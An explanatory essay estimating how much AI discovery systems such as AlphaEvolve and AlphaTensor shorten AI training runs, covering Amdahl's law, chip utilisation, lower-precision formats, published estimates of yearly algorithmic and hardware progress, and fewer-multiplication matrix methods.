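# How much mathematics and algorithm-discovery systems speed up AI training

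## How a faster part shortens a training run

A discovery system is an AI system that proposes algorithms or programs, tests each one automatically, and builds on the best. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve is the best known. Engineers have used such systems on problems in mathematics, data-centre scheduling and chip design, and on the software that trains AI models, where an AI system helps make its own successors cheaper to train. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) reported in *AlphaEvolve* that the system had made one operation used to train Google's Gemini models 23% faster, which cut Gemini's training time by 1%. The overall saving was much smaller because that operation takes up only a small part of the training time.

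### What a training run does

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, and training adjusts them. Each training step starts with a forward pass, in which the chips take a batch of text, split into words or pieces of words called tokens, and use the model to predict every next token. The backward pass then works out which small change to each parameter would have reduced the error, and the chips update all the parameters. A run repeats these steps over trillions of tokens.

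Almost all the arithmetic is matrix multiplication. The parameters sit in large rectangular tables, and each layer of the model multiplies the numbers that represent the tokens by those tables. A parameter costs about six operations per token: one multiplication and one addition in the forward pass, and roughly twice that in the backward pass. The textbook formula, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is

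operations per token ≈ 6 × parameters + 12 × layers × width × sequence length

The second term is the computation for attention, in which each token draws on other tokens in the text. Attention compares tokens with one another, so its total computation grows with the square of the text's length. A model of 8 billion parameters that reads 8,192 tokens at a time uses 58 billion operations per token, about 22% of them for attention, as calculated from the figures in *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026).

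An operation's share of training time can differ from its share of the arithmetic, because some operations keep a chip far busier than others. Kurzynski, Aga and Wu (2025), in *Chopper*, timed the training of Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, on eight AMD chips. Matrix multiplications took about 60% of the time in the forward and backward passes, and attention took more as the texts grew longer. *Scalable Training of Mixture-of-Experts Models with Megatron Core* (2026), from Nvidia, puts the share of matrix multiplication at about 70% for the much larger Llama 3 405B, but under 50% for DeepSeek-V3. That model, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a mixture of experts. Its 685 billion parameters are split among many sub-networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them, using 37 billion parameters. This design reduces the arithmetic per token but adds overhead.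 Sorting tokens for their experts takes about 9% of a layer's time even after tuning, the chips sit idle between small jobs, and without careful engineering, sending tokens between chips can take up to 60% of the whole run.

### Kernels and the search for better ones

A kernel is a small program that carries out one operation, such as a matrix multiplication, on an AI chip. Two kernels can do the same arithmetic at very different speeds. A chip multiplies numbers faster than it can fetch them from its main memory, so engineers cut big matrices into tiles and try to pick a tile size that keeps the arithmetic units supplied with data. The best size depends on the shape of the matrices, the shapes the chip processes most efficiently, its memory, and the other operations in the kernel. Engineers can search for a good size each time the matrix shapes change, which interrupts their colleagues'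 research, or they can write a general rule by hand, which requires detailed knowledge of the chip. Finding a rule is a natural job for a discovery system, because there are a great many candidates and the system can score each one by timing the kernel.

AlphaEvolve works as follows. A person supplies a complete program, marks the parts that may change, and writes the evaluator, the automatic test that scores each candidate, for example by measuring its running time. From then on the software repeats a cycle:

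1. It draws an earlier program from a database, with a few others as inspiration.
2. It puts these programs and their scores into a prompt for a language model.
3. The language model proposes an edit, and the software applies it.
4. The evaluator runs the new program, and the program goes into the database with its score.

Programs that score well return as starting points in later rounds. The database also keeps programs that differ from the current best, to stop the search from settling too early on one idea. To save computation, the evaluator can begin with quick tests and run more demanding ones only on candidates that pass. Novikov and colleagues consider about 100 hours of computing per candidate practical, because a search needs only thousands of proposals from the language model; FunSearch, their earlier system, used millions. When they gave the model the same starting program every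 time, so that new programs could not build on earlier ones, results got worse on both of the mathematical problems they tried.

This loop can work even if the language model is wrong most of the time, because bad programs get low scores and drop out. However, the method needs a problem a computer can grade, and it improves only what the evaluator measures. If the evaluator times a kernel, a faster kernel scores higher regardless of how much of the training run's time that kernel takes up.

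### Four factors in the cost of capability

To see where a faster kernel enters, it helps to split up what a developer gets for its money:

effective training compute = money spent × price-performance × utilisation × algorithmic efficiency

Price-performance is the peak chip speed that a dollar buys. Utilisation is the share of that theoretical peak that the run achieves. Algorithmic efficiency is how little computation a developer needs to reach a given level of capability, and its growth is also called software progress. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, uses a shorter version, in which effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gain from better algorithms and data. Training compute combines the first three factors above.

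In an invented example, a developer spends $1 million on Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, which buys 500,000 chip-hours. An H100 peaks at about 989 trillion operations per second in the usual number format, so the chips can perform at most 1.8 × 10²⁴ operations in that time. At 40% utilisation, the run performs 7 × 10²³. If better methods have halved the computation needed for a given capability, the older methods would have needed 1.4 × 10²⁴ operations to match this run.

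A faster kernel raises utilisation and leaves the other three factors unchanged. The chips cost the same and the model needs as much training as before, but the chips finish it sooner. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) defines the standard measure of utilisation as tokens processed per second, times the operations the model requires per token, divided by the chip's peak speed. Of these quantities, a faster kernel changes only tokens per second.

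Because the factors multiply, a 1% gain in any of them shortens the run by the same amount, but they are not independent. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (Tao, Bhagia and colleagues, 2026), which describes training software from the Allen Institute for AI, gives a hypothetical case in which a mixture-of-experts model needs half as many operations as an ordinary one. It finishes only 1.08 times as fast on badly suited software, compared with 1.67 times as fast on well-tuned software. The numbers are illustrative, but the group had met the problem in two of its own early set-ups. Some work on utilisation therefore speeds up the current run and also lets a developer benefit from an algorithmic gain that would otherwise not be realised. A simple measure of time saved against the old run will miss this second benefit.

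### From 23% to 1%: Amdahl's law

Suppose a run takes one unit of time and one part of it takes a share *f*. Engineers speed that part up by a speedup factor *s*, the old running time divided by the new; a factor of 1.23 means 23% faster. The part now takes *f*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *f*. The new total is

1 − *f* + *f*/*s*

and the time cut, the share of the old running time that the change saves, is the difference from 1:

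time cut = *f*(1 − 1/*s*)

This is a form of Amdahl's law, named after the computer architect Gene Amdahl, who made the underlying argument in 1967. As *s* grows, the time cut approaches *f* but never exceeds it. The table shows the formula's results for a part that takes about a twentieth of the run and for parts that take as large a share of the run as all the matrix multiplications in the timings above.

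| Share of the run (*f*) | Time cut at *s* = 1.23 | Time cut at *s* = 2 | Time cut if the part vanished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.3% | 1.0% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| 50% | 9.3% | 25% | 50% |
| 60% | 11.2% | 30% | 60% |
| 70% | 13.1% | 35% | 70% |

The first row is the Gemini case, worked backwards. A speedup factor of 1.23 cuts the kernel's own time by 1 − 1/1.23, or 18.7%. For that to shorten the whole run by 1%, the kernel must have taken 0.01/0.187 of the run, or about 5.3%. People also use "23% faster" loosely to mean "takes 23% less time", which would make the share 0.01/0.23, or about 4.3%. The rounding of the 1% matters more than the choice of reading, because if the true cut was anywhere from 0.5% to 1.5%, the share on the first reading was between 2.7% and 8%.

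So the kernel took roughly a twentieth of Gemini's training time, and a replacement that took no time at all would have saved about 5%. Each further improvement of the same size also saves less, because a faster kernel takes up less of the run. A second improvement of 23% would save only another 0.8% of the original time. The total saving is modest because the kernel's share was small, so it is a poor measure of how good the search was. If the same 23% improvement had applied to every matrix multiplication in a run like those that Nvidia and Kurzynski's group timed, it would have cut training time by 9% to 13%.

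The formula assumes that the rest of the run takes as long as it did before. This assumption can fail badly because chips do several things at once, so a time cut calculated from one kernel's share is only an estimate until somebody times the full run. Tao and colleagues tested a way to hide the traffic of tokens between chips behind other computation. That traffic took up 14.8% of the run, so hiding all of it without slowing anything else would have made training at most 17% faster. They overlapped 72% of it with computation, but training became only 1% faster. Total communication time nearly doubled, matrix multiplications took 20% longer and attention took 17% longer, partly because the two kinds of work competed for the same parts of the chip and partly because the method splits the work into smaller, less efficient pieces. A change can also speed up other parts of the run. Kurzynski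 and colleagues found that a newer version of the software that divides a model among chips let those chips hold a clock speed 20% to 25% higher on nearly the same power, probably because it used memory more steadily. Many operations became faster although their kernels had not changed.

### The ceiling on utilisation

A chip cannot run faster than its theoretical peak, so better kernels can make a run at utilisation *u* at most 1/*u* times as fast on the same chips and in the same number format. For example, a run at 40% of peak can become at most 2.5 times as fast.

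Recent training runs have reached widely different shares of their chips' peak speed. The main training phase in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) ran at 21% of peak on Nvidia's B300 chips, or 18% counting the slow periods after restarts. Tao and colleagues reached 34% to 40% on the same type of chip. Those are the best readings from runs that sent tokens to experts at random, which spreads the load evenly. When the model routed the tokens, speed fell by about 1% in one configuration and 9% in another. On older H100 chips, *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian language models, reached 48% to 52% for its middle sizes and markedly less for its smallest and largest. The models in *Deep Ignorance* (2025), a study of filtered training data, trained at 56%.

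| Run | Chips | Utilisation | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Beam Model Technical Report* | B300 | 21% (18% with restarts) | 4.8× (5.6×) |
| Tao and colleagues | B300 | 34–40% | 2.5–2.9× |
| *Neurograf v1*, middle sizes | H100 | 48–52% | 1.9–2.1× |
| *Deep Ignorance* | H100 | 56% | 1.8× |

These models differ in size and design, so the table does not rank the teams. Google trains Gemini on its own chips, and Gemini's utilisation may fall elsewhere in the range. Still, assuming 40% utilisation looks reasonable, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* recommends 40% as a target.

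The last column overstates the possible speedup, because even a matrix multiplication run on its own falls short of the advertised peak. *Deep Ignorance* cites 794.5 trillion operations per second as the most that an H100 achieves in practice, against a nominal 989 trillion. Against that lower peak, the paper's own utilization is 70% rather than 56%, and a run at 40% of nominal peak could speed up by a factor of at most 2.0 rather than 2.5.

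Much of the remaining gap also has causes that a kernel search cannot directly address. On the AMD chips that Kurzynski's group studied, the largest was reduced clock speed, because the chips slow down under load to stay within their power limits. This contributed more to the gap than idle arithmetic units, competition between communication and computation, or delays in launching kernels. Restarts lowered Beam's figure from 21% to 18%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* puts communication at 10% to 15% on 64 chips, and adds 15% to 25% for idle time when engineers divide a model's layers among four groups of chips that must wait for one another. A discovery system could in principle work on scheduling and communication too, but it would need an evaluator that times them, which takes far more computing than timing a kernel.

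The standard measure of utilisation counts the operations a model nominally requires, regardless of how many the chip performs. A method of multiplying matrices that needs fewer multiplications would therefore raise measured utilisation, and could in theory push it past 100%. Kernels that do the ordinary arithmetic, including those with better tiling, cannot exceed 100%.

### How lower precision raises the ceiling

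Engineers can raise the peak itself by storing numbers in fewer bits. Most of the figures above refer to BF16, which uses 16 bits per number. Chips process the 8-bit format FP8 twice as fast. A B300 peaks at 2,250 trillion operations per second in BF16 and 4,500 trillion in FP8. In the 4-bit format FP4, it peaks at 13,500 trillion, six times the BF16 figure. The lower precision appears to do little harm to the model if engineers are careful. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V3 largely in FP8. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025) reports a relative loss of accuracy below 0.25% against BF16 in trials on two other models, of 16 billion and 230 billion parameters.

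Doubling a chip's peak speed shortens a training run by less than half, because only the multiplications speed up (Amdahl's law again) and the chip must first convert numbers into the smaller format. In tests by Tao and colleagues on layers with 16 experts, FP8 sped up multiplications with matrices 4,096 numbers wide by a factor of 1.70 when the inputs were already in the right format, and 1.43 when the timing included conversion. With matrices 1,024 wide, FP8 took about three times as long as BF16. Their 1.2-trillion-parameter model trained in FP8 at 858 trillion operations per second per chip, about the same speed as their smaller BF16 models, partly because it was so large that the chips had to repeat some calculations to save memory.

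Utilisation percentages also depend on which format's peak is used as the divisor. Those 858 trillion operations are 38% of the B300's BF16 peak and 19% of its FP8 peak. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* divides by the peak of whichever format the run uses. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* and Tao's group divide by the BF16 peak throughout, which makes different runs easier to compare, but the figure for an FP4 run then no longer shows how busy the chip is. In the four-factor accounting, the gain from a new format can be counted under either price-performance or utilisation. The product is the same as long as both factors use the same peak.

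New formats and chips also create work for kernel developers. Training an expert layer takes three kinds of matrix multiplication, and Tao's group ran two of them in FP8. For the third, the earlier steps left the FP8 data in an arrangement that the chip's fast instructions could not use. A prototype kernel that worked with the data in that arrangement took 1.45 milliseconds on a typical size, while converting the data back to BF16 and using a well-tuned older kernel took 0.33 milliseconds, so the group kept the older kernel. The factor of 2.5 is therefore a limit for one chip and one format. Each time the hardware changes, its peak speed rises before kernels can make full use of it, so some of the discovery systems' contribution will be to regain the utilisation that developers had already reached on the previous generation.

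## How much algorithms and chips improve each year

Training gets cheaper every year even without discovery systems, so one way to judge a 1% cut in training time is by how long the usual improvements take to achieve the same cut. Researchers have estimated growth rates for two of the four factors in effective training compute. Most estimates for algorithmic efficiency fall between 3× and 16× a year, with very wide margins of error, and the price-performance of chips has grown by about 49% a year since 2023. There is less evidence for utilisation, the factor that a faster kernel raises, and it comes mostly from gains human engineers have made on unchanged chips.

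### Estimates of algorithmic efficiency

The often-cited figure of 3× a year comes from Epoch AI's *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024). The group compared how well 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 predicted text. Larger models and more training data explained part of the improvement, and the group credited the rest to better algorithms. It estimated that the computation needed for a given performance halved every 8 months (95% confidence interval: 5 to 14 months), which is 2.8× a year. Anson Ho, the lead author, has since given a much wider interval of 1.5× to 64× a year, based on updated data, in *The Least Understood Driver of AI Progress* (2026), a survey of the literature for Epoch AI's newsletter. The 2024 study covers only pretraining, the first phase, in which a model learns to predict general text. It excludes post-training, in which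 developers teach the model to follow instructions and to reason. The study's data end in 2023, but figures of this age are still used. For example, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of 2× to 6× a year from a 2024 study.

Later work measures capability by benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions or tasks. Models soon score near 100% on any one benchmark, so Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale. They then assumed that

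capability = *k* × ln(training compute) + *b*

where *k* is the capability that extra computation buys and *b* is the quality of the algorithms and data. If *b* rises by Δ*b* in a year, the computation needed for a fixed capability falls by a factor of exp(Δ*b*/*k*). To find *k*, the group used three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta had trained each generation at several sizes with the same recipe. The average *k* was 0.168. Among the most capable models, *b* rose by 0.297 a year, which gives exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year. Small errors in *k* have large effects because it divides the exponent. The three generations on their own gave 4×, 5× and 20×, and their confidence intervals together ran from 1× to 50×.

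*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) measures capability more practically, by the length of the software tasks that AI agents complete half the time, counted in the time a person would need. It uses Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 to estimate how much extra computation alone lengthens those tasks. Actual task lengths grew faster than extra computation could explain. An improvement in algorithmic efficiency of about 3.5× a year would account for the difference, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.9× to 37×.

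A simpler method is to pick a level of capability and measure how quickly the computation needed to train a model to that level falls. Aaron Scher's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) did this for a dozen levels of a widely used index, with models from 2023 to 2025. The median reduction was 16× a year and a weighted average was nearly 60×, but individual levels ranged from 2× to 30,000×. Scher's guess, based on other evidence as well, was 20×, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×. A reader objected that the result depended on two models trained with unusually large amounts of computation, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16× and the weighted average fell to 44×.

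Scher's figure measures catch-up progress, which is how quickly the compute needed to match an existing capability falls. Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because followers know the goal is attainable and can train on the output of stronger models. A developer of a frontier model such as Gemini has less of that help, so 16× is probably too high for its own training runs.

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) found that the cost of using a model to reach a given benchmark score fell by 5× to 10× a year between April 2024 and late 2025. Some of that fall reflects cheaper hardware and competition between sellers. The researchers therefore repeated the analysis with open-weight models, which anyone can run and sellers can hardly mark up, and divided by the fall in hardware prices. This left a fall of about 3× a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the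 Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts this estimate at 3.22×, with a 90% interval of 1.54× to 6.75×. The estimate is only indirect evidence about training, since a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on training it.

In February 2026, Anson Ho's best guess was that algorithms improve 10× a year, counting both pretraining and post-training, with an 80% interval of 2× to 50×. Ho calls the evidence shoddy but notes that several methods point to at least a severalfold gain each year. One simple check compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI. gpt-oss-20b used about as much training compute but does far better on a test of general knowledge, which implies a gain of 2× to 5× a year.

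| Estimate | What it measures | Growth a year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2024 | Text prediction, 2012–2023 | 2.8×, usually rounded to 3× | 1.8–5.3×, later 1.5–64× (95%) |
| Ho and colleagues | Combined benchmark scores | 6× | 1–50× |
| Whitfill and colleagues | Length of software tasks | 3.5× | 1.9–37× (95%) |
| Scher | Catching up with earlier models | 16× (median) | 2–200× (80%, around a guess of 20×) |
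| *The Price of Progress* | Price of running models | 3× | 1.5–6.8× (90%) |
| Anson Ho, 2026 | Judgement on all the evidence | 10× | 2–50× (80%) |

### Why the estimates disagree

The first problem is that companies rarely publish how much compute they used, so a trend may be based on only a few models. Anson Ho gives an extreme example. GPT-5 came out about a month after xAI's Grok 4 and performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating that fivefold monthly gain over a year would give 5¹², or about 244 million×.

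Some of the statistical methods also assume that all developers have equally good algorithms and data at any given date. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found very large differences in efficiency among 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. The paper estimates that the most efficient developer used computation about 60 times as effectively as small developers. Even within one company, a model at the 90th percentile of efficiency got 41 times as much out of its computation as one at the 10th. A method that ignores these differences will overstate progress if efficient developers tend to train smaller models, and understate it if they tend to train larger ones. Anson Ho concedes that, if an argument by Parker Whitfill is right, the true growth rate could be up to nine times slower than one of Ho's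 own papers estimated. Mertens and colleagues allow for differences between companies and still find that methods shared across the industry improved 7.5-fold between the first and last parts of their period, or about 3.5× a year measured from midpoint to midpoint.

Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most of this progress comes from better training data rather than better algorithms. Developers used to train on lightly cleaned web pages. They now filter the text heavily, generate some of it with other models, and tailor it to the tasks they care about. Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han tested the idea in *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026). For each year from 2019 to 2025, they took one published training recipe and one public collection of text, then trained small models on combinations of the two. At a budget of 10¹⁹ operations, six years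 of better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by 12×, and better recipes reduced it by 3.7×. Both changes together reduced it by 1.57× a year, or about 15× over the six years, well short of the 44× that would result if the two gains multiplied.

Patel and Han's experiment is the cleanest evidence on the split between data and algorithms, because they chose what to vary. Their yearly rate is probably too low for frontier models, though, because the experiment leaves out post-training and synthetic data, and because some recipe changes mainly keep very large runs stable and do nothing for a small one. The split may also shift with model size, since a small model has little capacity to spare for poor text and gains more from careful filtering.

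Distillation, or training a small model on the output of a larger one, also inflates some estimates. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97% of the capability of Google's BERT with 3% of its training compute. Researchers usually leave out the compute used to train the larger model, which makes DistilBERT look about thirty times more efficient. Ho and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models, while Scher included them, arguing that developers who are catching up can use existing models this way.

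### Innovations that pay off only at scale

All the yearly rates in the table assume that a better method saves the same proportion of computation in a small run as in a large one. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) found that this is false for the most important innovation of the period, the transformer. This is the design behind today's language models, and it replaced an older design called the LSTM from 2017 onwards. In the small models the group trained, the LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a better one. When they removed four improvements made since 2017 from a modern transformer, its disadvantage against the full version stayed about the same at every size they tried.

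They then extended these curves to 1.3 × 10²² operations, a typical size for a notable model in 2023 but well below the largest runs of that year. At that scale, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would cut the compute needed by a factor of 352. Chinchilla scaling, a 2022 correction to the balance between parameters and training data, would cut it by a further factor of 3.7, and the innovations that work equally well at every size would add a factor of only 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,360× over 11 years, or 2.1× a year. An earlier version of the paper, cited by Anson Ho, gave 2.23× a year. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of the gain comes from transformers and Chinchilla scaling, the two innovations whose benefit depends on scale.

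A developer that adopted the transformer in 2018 and then only bought more chips would therefore seem to improve its algorithms every year. The measured rate also depends on the model used as the baseline. A series of ever-larger mixture-of-experts transformers gains 63% a year in efficiency relative to an LSTM, but nothing relative to an ordinary transformer, over which its advantage stays at 2×.

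The main weakness of this account is how far it extrapolates. The experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ operations, while the runs they are meant to explain used 10²² or more, so a small error in the slope of a curve would greatly change the totals. The finding may also reflect what developers were looking for more than what exists. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that developers found algorithms suited to large runs because their runs were growing, and that with a fixed supply of computation they might have found methods that make better use of small runs. Either way, progress at a fixed amount of computation has probably been slower than the headline rates. When the trend is slower, any given speedup equals more years of progress and so looks larger.

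### Counting the same gain twice

Steven Byrnes, who stresses that he has no experience of training language models, gives a still lower estimate based on much of the same evidence. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), he argues that apart from the transformer and Chinchilla scaling, changes to the core learning algorithm have improved efficiency by less than a factor of 10 since 2018, or about 30% a year. He counts better data separately, and also separates out kernels and other hardware-specific work. Hardware-specific work never stops, because the hardware keeps changing, but the gains on any one chip are limited and so cannot compound indefinitely.

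Byrnes also suspects that some company figures count hardware-specific work twice. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2025 that efficiency was improving by about 4× a year, and he included ways to run a model more efficiently on its hardware in his description of these gains. If a company's utilisation falls from 60% to 40% when it moves to a larger cluster, and its engineers bring it back to 60%, the run becomes 1.5 times as fast as it would have been. Anyone who records this as an algorithmic gain, but also assumes 60% utilisation when calculating the gain from the new chips, counts it twice. Gains from a discovery system that tunes kernels for a new generation of chips can be counted twice in the same way.

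### Price-performance of chips

Chip progress can be measured more reliably than algorithmic progress because chip prices and specifications are easier to observe. In a 2026 estimate covering 24 kinds of AI chip, Epoch AI divided the combined peak speed of the chips sold each quarter by what buyers paid for them, in constant 2025 dollars. From the start of 2023 to the end of 2025, the average dollar bought about 49% more speed each year, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. At that rate, speed per dollar doubles every 1.7 years.

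The growth was only 6% a year until mid-2024, while buyers spent much of their money on Nvidia's H100, whose price was falling slowly. It then rose to roughly 100% a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. By the end of 2025, a dollar spent on the GB300, a Blackwell chip, bought 2.3 times as much peak speed as a dollar spent on an H100. The data cover only a few years and one change of generation, so they are weak evidence for a long-run rate. Byrnes uses an older Epoch figure of 30% a year.

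The 49% figure leaves out most of the benefit of lower precision. Epoch multiplies operations per second by the number of bits in the format, so a chip that processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers scores the same in both formats. A developer that moves its training from BF16 to FP8 can gain that extra speed on top of the trend.

Nvidia's sales dominate the average, so it is a rough guide for Google. Google designs its own chips, and Epoch prices them at what Google pays its manufacturing partners. On that basis, the TPU v6e, a recent Google chip, delivers 5.9 times as much peak speed per dollar as the H100. An outside buyer would probably pay more for the chip and so get less speed per dollar, but Epoch's price may be close to the cost that matters when Google trains Gemini.

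Better chips explain only part of the growth in computation. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the training compute of the largest models has grown about 5× a year. If price-performance improves 1.49× a year, most of the remaining factor of about 3.4 must come from larger budgets.

### What engineers gain on unchanged chips

Neither measure so far captures the work of discovery systems that write kernels. The closest human equivalent is writing a new kernel to replace an old one on the same chip. FlashAttention, a widely used family of attention kernels that first appeared in 2022, includes several examples.

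The second version, described in *FlashAttention-2* (2023), ran 1.7 to 3 times as fast as the first on the same Nvidia A100 chips, but complete training runs became at most 1.3 times as fast. If attention became twice as fast, Amdahl's law implies that it had taken nearly half of the original running time in the runs that gained the most. That is plausible for these tests, which used models of 1.3 and 2.7 billion parameters on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. Larger models usually spend a smaller share of their time on attention, so they would have gained less. A speedup of 1.3 times about a year after the first version is therefore a very good result.

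The next two versions were mainly adaptations to new chips. Blackwell chips multiply matrices about twice as fast as the previous generation, but the units that calculate exponentials, which attention also needs, did not speed up as much. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*, FlashAttention-4 works around this by approximating the exponentials with ordinary multiplications and additions, and by overlapping more of the remaining steps. Most of its benefit comes from making the new chip's speed usable, so the same gain is easy to count twice, once for the chip and once for the algorithm.

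*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling* (Stashuk, Yu and Shah, 2026) presents a kernel that is on average 7.3% faster than FlashAttention-4 on the same B200 chip. That average covers 24 cases, some of which don't matter for training language models. Language models use causal attention, in which each token draws only on earlier ones. In the causal cases, the new kernel was 8.0% faster in the backward pass and 1.5% slower in the forward pass.

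The backward pass of attention requires about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as the forward pass. If the running times are in the same proportion, the new kernel cuts the time spent on causal attention by about 5%. That would shorten a training run by 1% if the run spends a fifth of its time on attention. Engineers from Meta and the research firm Colfax would thus have reduced training time about as much as AlphaEvolve did for Gemini, by improving a kernel that other specialists had already tuned closely.

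Results for whole training systems are harder to use. MLPerf Training is an industry benchmark that times how long companies' machines take to train a set of models. insideHPC's *MLCommons Releases MLPerf AI Training v5.1 Results* (November 2025) reported that two generative AI tests had improved since the previous round by more than Moore's law would predict, but it did not separate gains from chips and software. For the June 2026 round, Nvidia describes several software optimisations, including a way to launch all the kernels of a training step together. Its *MLPerf Benchmarks* page also reports that the GB300 trained up to 1.6 times as fast as the GB200 at the same scale, but this compares two different chips. None of these figures isolates what engineers gained on one chip over a year.

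Training a model as good as OpenAI's GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, and a recent open project called nanochat does it for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests cheaper hardware might account for a factor of 6, better learning algorithms for 5, better data for 8, and hardware-specific optimisation for 2.5. The split is guesswork, but a 2.5-fold gain from hardware-specific optimisation over seven years would be 14% a year. Together, the examples suggest engineers gain between a few percent and a few tens of percent a year on unchanged chips. That is much slower than the growth in algorithmic efficiency and probably slower than the growth in price-performance.

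### Converting a speedup into days of trend

Days of trend are the time that the usual yearly improvement takes to deliver a gain of the same size. If a factor improves by *g* each year, it improves by *g*^(*t*/365) in *t* days. Setting this equal to the speedup factor and solving for *t* gives

days of trend = 365 × ln(speedup factor) / ln(yearly factor)

Cutting training time by 1% speeds up training by a factor of 1/0.99, or 1.0101. At a growth rate of 3× a year, that equals 365 × ln(1.0101)/ln(3), or 3.3 days of progress. The table shows the equivalent number of days for this and larger speedups of a whole training run, at the growth rate of price-performance and at two growth rates for algorithmic efficiency.

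| Gain for the whole run | Chips, 1.49× a year | Algorithms, 3× a year | Algorithms, 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time cut of 1% | 9 days | 3.3 days | 1.6 days |
| Speedup factor 1.1 | 87 days | 32 days | 15 days |
| Speedup factor 1.3 | 240 days | 87 days | 42 days |
| Speedup factor 2 | 634 days | 230 days | 110 days |
| Speedup factor 2.5 | 839 days | 304 days | 145 days |

A 1% time cut shortens a 100-day run by one day, however fast algorithms are improving. The 3.3 days of trend are how long ordinary algorithmic progress, at 3× a year, would take to reduce the compute needed for the same run by 1%. It would take about 110 successive 1% cuts to equal one year of progress at 3×, and about 230 at 10×. The last row shows the most that better kernels could add to a run at 40% utilisation in the same number format, which equals ten months of algorithmic progress at 3×.

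The disagreement over algorithmic efficiency matters less here than the spread of estimates suggests, because the formula uses the logarithm of the yearly factor. A 1% cut in training time equals about one day of progress at 50× a year, the top of Anson Ho's range, 8 days at the 1.57× that Patel and Han measured in small models, and two weeks at Byrnes's 30% a year. One such cut is small at any of these rates. The comparison with chips depends heavily on the period. The same cut equaled about two months of progress when chip price-performance was growing by 6% a year, and about five days once it was doubling every year.

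The table compares sizes, but the quantities differ in kind because neither trend includes utilisation. Most estimates of algorithmic efficiency count the operations a model needs, and the chip trend uses peak speed. A faster kernel changes neither, and Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues give FlashAttention as an example of an advance their measure misses. *The Price of Progress* is a partial exception, because kernels that run a model faster also make it cheaper to sell. For the other estimates, the time a kernel saves adds to the trend, provided the kernel does more than restore utilisation lost in moving to a new chip.

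## Mathematical results that reduce the number of operations

Besides finding better kernels, which do the same arithmetic in less time, AI systems have found ways to do less arithmetic. Most of these results come with a proof, which is very reliable evidence because other people, and increasingly computers, can check every step. However, the proofs establish only how many operations a calculation needs. Somebody has to write the program and time it to learn whether a chip finishes sooner.

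### Multiplying matrices with fewer multiplications

Multiplying two 2 × 2 matrices the ordinary way takes eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a way to do it with seven, by multiplying sums and differences of the entries and combining the products. The entries can themselves be matrices, so the method also works on large matrices cut into four blocks, and it can be used again to multiply the blocks. Using it twice in this way, two 4 × 4 matrices can be multiplied with 49 multiplications, compared with 64 for the ordinary method.

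*Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) introduced AlphaTensor, a DeepMind system that searched for more methods of this kind by playing a game. *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (Chen and Jiang, 2026) explains that the game starts with a three-dimensional table of numbers that represents the problem (4 × 4 × 4 for 2 × 2 matrices). Each move stands for one multiplication, and the system scores higher for breaking the table down in fewer moves. AlphaTensor found a way to multiply a 4 × 5 matrix by a 5 × 5 matrix with 76 multiplications, where the previous best method took 80.

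The method with the fewest multiplications is not always the fastest, so DeepMind also rewarded AlphaTensor for short running times on particular chips. According to *Optimizing Matrix Multiplication*, an explainer from DeepLearning.AI, the resulting methods were a median of 8.5% faster than the usual implementation on Nvidia's V100 and 10.3% faster on Google's TPU chips. Google DeepMind reports speedups of 10% to 20% for large matrices on the V100 and the TPU v2.

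DeepMind timed these methods on real chips, and those timings are better evidence about training than an operation count. If a training run spent 60% of its time on matrix multiplications and all of them sped up by 8.5% to 10.3%, the run would be 4.7% to 5.6% shorter. But DeepMind timed the multiplications on their own, on chips that are now several generations old. No developer appears to have reported a training run that these methods made faster.

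In 2025 AlphaEvolve improved 14 of the best known methods for multiplying small matrices. The most famous of these multiplies two 4 × 4 complex matrices with 48 multiplications, the first improvement in 56 years on Strassen's 49 for such matrices. Novikov and colleagues explain that AlphaEvolve developed a search program, which then found the method.

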